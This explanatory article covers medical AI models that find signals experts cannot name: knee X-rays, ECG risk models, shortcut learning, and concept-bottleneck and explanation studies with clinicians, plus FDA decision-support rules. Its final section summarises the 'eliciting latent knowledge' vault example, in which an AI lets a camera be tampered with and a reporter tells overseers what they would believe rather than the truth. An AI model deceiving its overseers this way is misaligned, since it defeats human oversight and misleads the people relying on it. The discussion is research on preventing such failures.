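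In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested the assumption by training a neural network to predict pain directly from X-rays. Their data covered 4,172 patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, with 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. They measured pain by the patient's own answers to a questionnaire about that knee, not by the radiologist's grade. During training, the network also learned to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, such as bone spurs, but its pain predictions weren't limited to what those features capture.

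The table compares the network's score with the grade for 1,295 patients held out of training. R² is the share of the variation in pain that each measure explains.

| | Radiologist's grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained (R²) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Racial gap in pain accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Gap between income groups accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Gap between education groups accounted for | 8% | 30% |

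On the 100-point pain scale, Black patients averaged 10.6 points worse than the others. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade, but 6.1 among patients with the same network score. So the X-rays contained evidence about pain that the grade missed, and the grade missed more of it in Black patients. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but mixed groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much.

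Features that radiologists already knew, the grade and 18 others, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. The remaining 27% was still useful, because the score predicted pain just as strongly after the researchers held all 19 features fixed. However, some of that 27% may reflect known signs that nobody had scored, rather than undiscovered ones. Radiologists had recorded most of the 18 features only for patients who developed visible arthritis at some point, and the researchers assumed that everybody else had none of them.

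Comparing the network with the grade alone also exaggerates what a model would lose by using only experts' features, since radiologists record much more than the grade. About a fifth of the observations came with MRI scans, which radiologists had scored in detail. For these observations, the experts' MRI and X-ray features together explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the network explained 20% from the X-rays alone. This gap is smaller than the one with the grade alone, and it might be smaller still with the full MRI scores, which the researchers had reduced to ten yes-or-no items.

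The missing evidence could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace knees with higher grades. Pierson and her colleagues simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. Judging severity by the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%, without changing the total number of knees that count as severe. Nobody has tested whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

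The team also checked whether the network relied on false signals, such as a patient's race or income inferred from the X-ray. It still predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group. Accounting for the clinic, the patient's age, weight, past injuries and several other factors weakened the link between the network's score and pain by only about a fifth. When the researchers blotted out small patches of the image, the prediction changed most for patches around the joint. They then retrained the network five times, each time leaving out a different one of the five clinics and testing on it. On average, the network explained 13% of the variation in pain and 31% of the racial gap at the left-out clinic, compared with 10% and 7% for the grade.

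These checks make a simple artefact unlikely. But Pierson and her colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using, so radiologists have no new sign to look for.

### How the target affects the measured loss

Koh's concept bottleneck model lost no accuracy on knee X-rays from the same collection, but it predicted the grade, which radiologists base on the same concepts.

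A formula makes the difference exact. Let X be the image, C the concept values worked out from it, and Y the target. With unlimited data, predicting from C instead of X raises the lowest possible mean squared error by

E[ Var( E[Y | X] | C ) ]

E[Y | X] is the best possible prediction of Y from the image. The formula measures how much this prediction varies among images with the same concept values, then averages over all concept values. If the concepts fully determine Y, the prediction doesn't vary among such images and the loss is zero.

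Suppose that two equally common types of knee have the same concept values, but patients with one type average 70 on the pain scale and patients with the other average 90. An unrestricted network that can tell the types apart predicts 70 and 90. A model restricted to the concepts can do no better than predict 80 for both, which adds 10², or 100, to its mean squared error. If the models use the same images and concepts to predict the grade instead, and radiologists give both types a 2, the restriction adds no error.

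A benchmark whose correct answers come from the experts' own criteria therefore can't be used to find what those criteria miss. The sepsis model described earlier, which worked through an official definition, had the same advantage as Koh's knee model. High accuracy on such a target is also weak evidence of high accuracy on harder ones. Pierson's team trained a similar network to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variation, compared with 16% for pain.

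Even when experts define the target a model predicts, a test can show whether limiting the model to expert features reduces its capability, as long as the target isn't defined by those same features. For example, cardiologists define a leaking heart valve by ultrasound, so a model that predicts the ultrasound result from an ECG may find signs that cardiologists don't look for in ECGs.

### Heart disease that cardiologists can't see in an ECG

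EchoNext is a model of this kind, trained on ECGs paired with ultrasound scans to find disease of the heart's valves, walls and chambers. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that on 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext was right 77.3% of the time and 13 cardiologists were right 64.0%. The cardiologists saw only the ECG, without the history and examination they would normally have. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that showing them EchoNext's score raised their accuracy to 69%. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who started the project, told Physics World that after reading more than 10,000 ECGs he still could not see what the model detects in them.

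Results from new patients are encouraging but limited. In a small pilot study, 73% of the people whom EchoNext rated as high risk had unrecognised heart disease, according to Medical Dialogues. In June 2026, *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared EchoNext for six uses.

A model that predicts sudden cardiac death can use death certificates as its target. An implanted defibrillator can stop the abnormal heart rhythms that cause these deaths. To decide who needs one, doctors rely mostly on the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. This measure misses most sudden deaths, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock.

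In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ECGs from one region of Sweden, matched to death certificates. Two of the five researchers had also worked on the knee study. The team locked away 40% of the patients' data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper, then tested the final model on it. The model put 2.2% of the ECGs in a high-risk group, and 7.0% of those preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year. For patients with a low ejection fraction, the figure was 4.6%. The model's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a standard score for the risk of heart disease.

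Only 14% of the high-risk group had a known low ejection fraction. This could be partly because fewer than a quarter of the ECGs came from patients with a recorded measurement. But among patients whose ejection fraction was measured and normal, those the model flagged as high-risk still had a 6.4% rate of sudden death.

These comparisons show that the network found risk that current practice misses. They don't show how much accuracy it would lose if it were limited to approved features, because neither the ejection fraction nor the general risk score captures everything a cardiologist can read in an ECG. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the interesting part was the data the network had learned from, not the type of network. If so, the main advance was matching so many ECGs to deaths, and a readable model trained on the same data might also find something new.

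### A pattern that was true and dangerous

A drawback of outcomes recorded in hospitals is that they depend partly on what doctors did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A system that produced readable rules learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

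Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when given intensive care, 20% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthma patients and 11% for the rest. A hospital that used those figures to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, and their death rate would rise to 20%. Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients among them also had intensive care.

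The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew several ways to correct a neural network's treatment of asthma but had no good way to find other, similar patterns it had learned. In logistic regression, they could change the weight on asthma directly.

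In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to these patients, fitting a newer additive model that can include interactions between pairs of features to 14,199 records. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than those of two less readable methods, at 0.846 and 0.849. It learned the same pattern for asthma and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients also got help sooner. This time the researchers could see each effect on a graph and remove or redraw it.

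A list of approved features would not have stopped this mistake, since any doctor would accept asthma as relevant to pneumonia. The model got the direction of asthma's effect wrong, and a monotone constraint could have fixed that. Deleting asthma from the inputs would be less reliable, because a model could pick up some of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the records.

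An approved measurement can also reflect what doctors thought of the patient. The pneumonia records show a zero for a blood test of kidney function if nobody ordered it, and the model learned to associate that zero with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

Correcting the asthma effect would probably lower the model's score on the old records, where people with asthma did survive more often, but patients would lose nothing by it. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the uncorrected model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs correcting before it is used to guide treatment.

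### When the image gives away the answer

Images can carry traces of treatment too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A network trained to find collapsed lungs can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Surgeons' ink around suspicious moles creates the same problem for skin cancer models because, like the tube, it marks cases a doctor has already noticed.

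If one hospital supplies most of the X-rays of sick patients and another supplies most of the healthy ones, a network can predict disease by recognising the hospital's equipment or image settings. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tested how much networks rely on this shortcut. They built training sets in which every positive case came from one source and every negative case from another, then reversed the sources for the test. A model that recognised only the source would score 100% on data arranged like the training set and 0% after the reversal.

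When the sources were two large collections of chest X-rays, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.9% before the reversal to 0.1% after it. With skin images from hospitals in Barcelona and Vienna, it fell from 99.2% to 10.0%. Yang and colleagues built similar tests around patients' sex, age and race, among other things. In the X-ray test that reversed the link between age and disease, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 3.2%.

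### Building concepts from medical texts

To address this, Yang and colleagues built KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model that takes its concepts from medical literature. A language model searches 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and turns what it finds into 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows "ground-glass opacity", a hazy patch in the lung. Another language model answers these questions for a separate set of X-rays by reading their written reports, and the system trains a detector for each concept on those answers. The skin images had no reports, so a language model that can read images wrote captions for them.

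A weighted sum of the concept scores then gives the diagnosis. KnoBo also has a softer version of a monotone constraint. A language model labels each concept as evidence for or against a diagnosis, and training penalises weights that depart from these labels.

The table gives average accuracy. "Familiar" and "reversed" refer to the tests with a built-in shortcut, where guessing would be right half the time. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets, five for each type of image, which the researchers split at random.

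| Model | X-rays: familiar | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: familiar | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Concepts plus unnamed values | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo was seven to ten points less accurate than the ordinary network on familiar data but far more accurate after the reversal. On a mix of the two, KnoBo would be more accurate if reversed cases made up more than about 14% of the X-rays or 30% of the skin images. Hospitals rarely differ from one another as completely as the familiar and reversed data do, so the ordinary datasets are a better guide to everyday use. On those datasets, KnoBo trailed the best model in the table by 1.6 points on X-rays and 6.2 on skin images.

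The middle row suggests a risk in letting unnamed information into a bottleneck. That model used KnoBo's list of concepts but could correct its predictions with other information from the image, and it scored 28 points lower than KnoBo on reversed X-rays. It also used a cruder method to score concepts, but KnoBo reached 51.5% with a similarly crude one. The unnamed information probably accounts for much of the difference, since it lets the model use the shortcut.

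KnoBo's concepts didn't keep shortcuts out completely. Its accuracy on X-rays with the shortcuts reversed was 58.8%, not much better than guessing. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 52.3% when the two X-ray collections changed places, and to 38.8%, worse than guessing, when age was reversed. KnoBo's concept scores are probabilities rather than definite answers, so they may leak information about the source of an image. Even a perfectly measured concept could mislead it. If a harmless lung change is more common in old age, and all the sick patients in training are old, the change will look like a sign of disease.

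Without the direction penalty, KnoBo's accuracy on reversed X-rays dropped from 58.8% to 48.1%, while its accuracy on familiar ones rose by about two points. Experts contributed to KnoBo only indirectly, through their publications, although two medical students rated the concepts as highly relevant.

Later systems have also learned from expert text, but some, including the most accurate version in Harmanani and colleagues' guideline tests, let the diagnosis bypass the concepts, so it can again rely on shortcuts.

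### Telling a new sign from a shortcut

Test scores alone would do little to distinguish the knee network from the network that recognised hospitals, since both used something in the image that no radiologist had approved. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the original test.

An obvious first test of a signal is to try the model at another site. Obermeyer and colleagues applied their Swedish model unchanged to 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. It predicted dangerous heart rhythms there with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 in Sweden. They think American hospitals record these rhythms more completely. If so, some of the model's apparent errors in Sweden were gaps in the records. A model's score can therefore rise or fall at a new site for reasons unrelated to the signal.

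A model's risk estimates can also be wrong even when its ranking of patients stays accurate. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a small public version of EchoNext on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Its AUC was 0.79, against 0.82 on its original test data. But it gave patients an average 40% chance of having a narrowed aortic valve, when only 5% had one. It also overestimated the risk of individual conditions on the original test data, so the change of hospital did not cause the problem.

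Testing a model at a new site will not expose a shortcut that exists everywhere. Hospitals in many countries use chest drains, and many may treat pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. Researchers can instead account for likely explanations directly, as Pierson's team did with race, weight and clinic. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a 2026 review, claims that networks can predict death within a year even from ECGs that doctors read as normal. A network might do that partly by estimating the patient's age from the trace, so it matters whether researchers accounted for age. However, they can account only for explanations they have thought of and recorded.

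One way around that is to test the model on a placebo outcome, which it should not be able to predict if it works as its designers believe. Obermeyer and colleagues used records of cardiac arrests from a Taiwanese hospital, where staff had investigated the cause of each one. The model's AUC was 0.77 for distinguishing patients whose arrest came from an abnormal rhythm from other emergency patients, but only 0.58 for arrests with other causes, such as lung failure. If the model had merely recognised very sick people, it should have done about equally well on both. An AUC of 0.58 is still slightly better than chance, so general ill health may explain a little of the model's success.

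Altering a model's input can show what the model responds to. Blotting out patches of an image, as in the knee study, locates the important region but does not identify the sign within it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a second network to generate realistic ECGs. It started with a low-risk patient's trace and gradually changed the shape to raise the first network's estimate of risk. This showed the researchers which changes made that patient's ECG look more dangerous to the first network.

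Cardiologists already knew some of the changes as signs of heart disease, but one was new, as far as the researchers know. In one of the 12 views that an ECG records, the main spike normally ends with a sharp dip, but in the high-risk version it trailed off in a slur. The researchers measured the slur with a simple calculation that needs no neural network. This measurement predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous rhythms in the United States, even after they accounted for the standard ECG measurements. In Taiwan the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

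This lets cardiologists look for the sign without the network, debate its cause and decide whether to approve it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the cause is scar tissue spread thinly through the heart muscle, which scatters the electrical signal. A small set of heart scans fits this explanation, though they call it speculative. The slur may not account for all of the network's accuracy, so a model restricted to approved features could include it and still be less accurate than the network.

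Even a real and visible sign may not help patients. In Sweden, high-risk patients who had a defibrillator suffered 54% fewer sudden deaths than the researchers' statistical model predicted. For patients with a low ejection fraction, the same method gave a 68% reduction, which is within the range found in randomised trials and is some reason to trust the method. But doctors had chosen who received a defibrillator, and those patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Obermeyer and colleagues say a randomised trial is crucial, because many promising predictors have failed to identify patients who benefit.

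Trials of other AI systems that read ECGs justify the caution. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review, these systems led to earlier detection of heart disease in randomised trials, but not to fewer deaths, fewer hospital admissions for heart failure or more patients starting the recommended drugs. The trials may have been too small or too short to detect such benefits, and earlier detection can't help patients whose treatment stays the same.

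A trial called SAGE is now testing whether ECG screening with EchoNext in emergency departments improves the detection and care of heart disease. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, doctors treated one participant for asthma and sent him home, but EchoNext identified him as high risk from his ECG. The trial covers eight emergency departments and is due to end in 2026, according to Physics World.

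## Whether expert terms help people catch a model's mistakes

A cardiologist who can't see what EchoNext detects in an ECG can only accept its warning or ignore it. The usual argument for expert terms is that they let people check a model's reasoning. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice the mistakes.

### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

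Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two such experiments with 705 people recruited online. In one, participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate. In the other, they sorted photographs of two similar species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that a concept bottleneck model was right about eight and wrong about two. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

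Participants were randomly divided into four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update.

Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. The sparrow concepts, such as a striped chest, were easy to see even though the birds were unfamiliar. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the main flaw in the usual bird labels.

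| Share of correct answers | No help | Model's answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last row follow from the rows above it.

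On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them. But concepts helped people with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer judged 55% of these emails correctly, while those who also saw fixed concepts judged 68% correctly. Because these emails were only a fifth of the total, a gain of 13 points on them adds less than three points to overall accuracy. The model got 8% of ordinary test emails wrong, and at that rate the same gain would add about one point.

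This is direct evidence that named concepts can help people catch mistakes, but it comes from only six misclassified emails. Bogani and colleagues report a significant gain only for the group that couldn't edit the concepts, although the group that could edit them saw the same ones.

The sparrow experiment did not replicate the result. Both groups that saw concepts were more accurate than people without help, but neither was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. When the model was wrong, all three groups with help seem to have done worse than people without it. Those differences were not statistically significant, and there were only four misclassified photographs, but the results give no sign that seeing the concepts protected people from the model's wrong answers.

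### When editing the concepts helped

People were more likely to change a concept when the model had it wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Editing was associated with better answers only on sparrows, where people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't.

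About a third of the people who could edit concepts never changed one. Without them, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rises from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. The group's accuracy on the sparrows the model got wrong rises from 60% to 65%. Leaving out the equivalent people in the email experiment makes no difference.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when people interact with the model. The experiments can't separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts.

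Bogani and colleagues caution that the people who chose to edit in the third condition may have been more motivated to begin with. They doubt that motivation explains the whole improvement, since leaving out the people who never edited did not raise accuracy on emails. But motivation may matter more for sparrows, where the evidence is visible in a photograph, than for emails, where it depends on tone. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and in that comparison the option to edit raised accuracy on sparrows by only one percentage point, from 82% to 83%.

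When a bird is an unusual member of its species, the model can detect all six features correctly and still misidentify it. Editing can't help in that case because the display shows no mistakes to correct.

### Better decisions without better checking

An explanation can raise people's average accuracy without helping them spot mistakes. Suppose the advice is wrong in a share e of cases. An explanation raises the share of correct advice that people follow by a, and lowers the share of wrong advice that they correct by b. Their accuracy then changes by

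(1 − e)a − eb

If the advice is right 80% of the time and people become five percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises by three points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), even though they catch fewer mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they corrected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

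In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw an AI system's answer. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, and many would have done better to accept its answers without any explanation.

### Dermatologists with explanations in their own terms

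The people in these experiments were not experts in the task. A dermatologist knows what a melanoma's border looks like, so might get more from an explanation that mentions the border. Few researchers have built tools that could test this. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, only eight of which used written explanations based on concepts dermatologists know.

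*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested such a system with 116 clinicians. The system is a predictive checklist that uses a neural network to detect ten signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the experts' annotations.

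The clinicians first diagnosed images without the system's help. They then saw the system's diagnosis, and finally its diagnosis together with the signs it had found, described in words and marked on the image.

| | System's diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the system, all cases | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
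| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |
| Average confidence score | about 7.5 | about 7.8 | Yes |
| Average trust score | about 6.7 | about 7.0 | Yes |

The clinicians had a balanced accuracy of 66.2% when working alone, so almost all the improvement came from seeing the diagnosis. The explanations made them more confident and more trusting but did not measurably improve their accuracy.

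The reported increases of 12% for confidence and 18% for trust overstate these effects. They appear to be averages of the percentage changes for individual images, which give extra weight to increases from low scores. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. The average scores rose by about 3%. The clinicians were also seeing the images for a second time, which could have made them more confident regardless of what the system showed them.

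Clinicians trusted the system slightly more when its reasons overlapped with the ones they had given. But overlap is a weak guide to whether a diagnosis is right, because clinicians differ a lot in the signs they pick out. On a scale from 0 (no shared signs) to 1 (identical lists), two clinicians looking at the same lesion scored 0.28 on average, while a clinician and the system scored 0.27. A doctor whose reasons differ from the system's has little cause to suspect a mistake, since a colleague's would probably differ just as much.

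A follow-up had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But the dermatologists again saw the explanations on a second look at the same images, and no comparison group looked twice without them, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2.8-point gain came from the explanations.

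The team also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists fixated on more points when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex, which suggests they were working harder. If doctors look most closely when they already disagree, they will look less closely when the system gives wrong advice that they find convincing.

Letting doctors correct a model's concepts has not yet made the doctors more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model that correctly diagnosed seven of ten skin images. The seven clinicians who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who never did. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis.

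Furby and colleagues suggest that editing concepts helps doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy. Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they edited a concept, close to its 70% accuracy, and on 82% of the images where they didn't. But doctors who already doubt a diagnosis are more likely to edit concepts, so the editing may not have caused the lower agreement. Agreeing with 66% of the model's diagnoses also helps only if those diagnoses are correct. The study is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

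### Radiologists and false alarms

The clearest gain among professionals came from explanations that did not use expert terms. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw only an AI system's assessment, while the other also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without the heatmap and 83.8% with it. The groups were separate, so the difference can't be due to radiologists seeing the same images a second time.

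Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without them. This makes sense, because radiologists can check the area a heatmap highlights and see that nothing is there, but the heatmap may not highlight a lesion the model missed. A list of medical signs has the same weakness if the model failed to detect the important one.

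### Do familiar terms make wrong advice more persuasive?

Expert terms may make a model's mistakes harder to catch. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations supporting an AI system's answer led people to rely on it too much, because they believed plausible text without examining it closely. Professionals are likely to find an explanation more plausible when it uses their own terms.

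*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared several kinds of explanation for judging how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists most trusted the kind closest to clinical reasoning. A simpler kind let them verify individual lesions, which helped them find local errors but was not enough for judging the overall stage. The explanation doctors trust most may therefore not be the best one for finding a particular mistake.

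The results are less clear when the model's advice is wrong. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised agreement with wrong diagnoses by about five points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of about one point to a rise of 11. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which the type of explanation made no difference to over-reliance, confidence or trust. In the email experiment, concepts helped people resist wrong answers.

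Familiar terms may therefore make wrong advice more persuasive in some settings, but these experiments haven't established that. To do so, an experiment would need to give professionals the same wrong advice with equally detailed explanations, some in familiar terms and some not, and compare how often they accept it. Trust ratings wouldn't be enough, because a doctor may trust a system more and still reject just as many of its mistakes.

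### The American rule on independent review

American law already favors software whose advice doctors can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, so developers can sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exemption. The agency revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the legal framework is unchanged. As the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out, software must meet four conditions:

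1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as an ECG, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

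The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by listing the software's inputs and explaining their relevance. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, it recommends that the software show the relevant facts and identify missing information. Developers may enable independent review in other ways.

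In the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify if doctors can't tell which information it used or which variables most influenced its recommendation, even if its developer trained it on 100,000 cases.

The rule also favours inputs that experts already accept. Information about a patient counts under the second condition if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to care. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, the software becomes a regulated device. The developer can still use the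 variants but may have to give the FDA evidence that they help.

However, the exemption does not require a simple model. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods that software may use, as long as doctors get enough information to review its advice. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design makes independent review possible, but it doesn't ask developers to prove that a stated reason produced the recommendation, or that doctors who review the reasons catch more mistakes.

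Software can explain its output well and still be regulated as a device. The melanoma system describes lesions in dermatologists' own terms, but it is a device because it analyses images. A sepsis alarm is also a device, however clearly it cites temperature and heart rate, because the FDA thinks a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm. According to a National Law Review analysis, the 2026 revision added urgency and the level of automation to the factors the FDA considers under the fourth condition. In August 2026, the FDA began a public consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, so the rules for those devices may change (FDA, 2026).

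The FDA is concerned about urgency because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. People probably check less when time is short, but doctors can miss mistakes even when they have time. The clinicians in the first melanoma study were judging images, not treating emergencies, and they still agreed with most of the system's wrong diagnoses, with or without an explanation.

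## Overseeing systems that know more than the experts

Doctors can review the basis of a recommendation only if they can recognise it. They would be unable to do this for the network that predicted knee pain from X-rays, because it relied partly on something in the image that radiologists can't name.

Suppose experts' criteria give the right answer for 80 patients out of 100. A system is right about the same 80 and about ten more for whom the criteria give the wrong answer, because it uses a pattern that nobody has named. If the system may use only the criteria, it gets those ten wrong. If it may use the pattern but must explain its answers through the criteria, it gets the ten right. But it then has to apply the criteria selectively or incorrectly to support those answers, which hides the real reason for them.

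The choice is less stark when the system's advantage has another source. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways a system could outperform people: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A system that only calculates further than people can give its reasons in terms experts already use, though the explanation may be too long to read. If a system combines familiar signs in a new way, experts need no new terms but would have to accept a new rule. Knowledge that people lack may require both new terms and new rules.

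### Translating what a model has learned

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get a system to report what it has learned. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In some, a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must have some internal representation of the tampering.

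People could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state. They would train it on simple cases where they know the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds what the system has represented about the diamond and puts it into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply reliable training answers for those cases. If some training answers are wrong because people were fooled, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

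An explanation component trained on clinicians' explanations could fail in the same way. It might learn to write what a clinician would say about the patient's chart, which would be misleading for the ten extra patients. Earlier tests showed that language models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers, but a human simulator could pass any test whose correct answers come from human judgement.

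Translation is harder when the model and its overseers divide the world differently. A person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the model might record what is at every point in space. The reporter can translate this easily by searching the points for the diamond and seeing which description fits. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think a clean clash between physical theories is unlikely and worry more about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal steps don't resemble anything a person would recognise as a concept.

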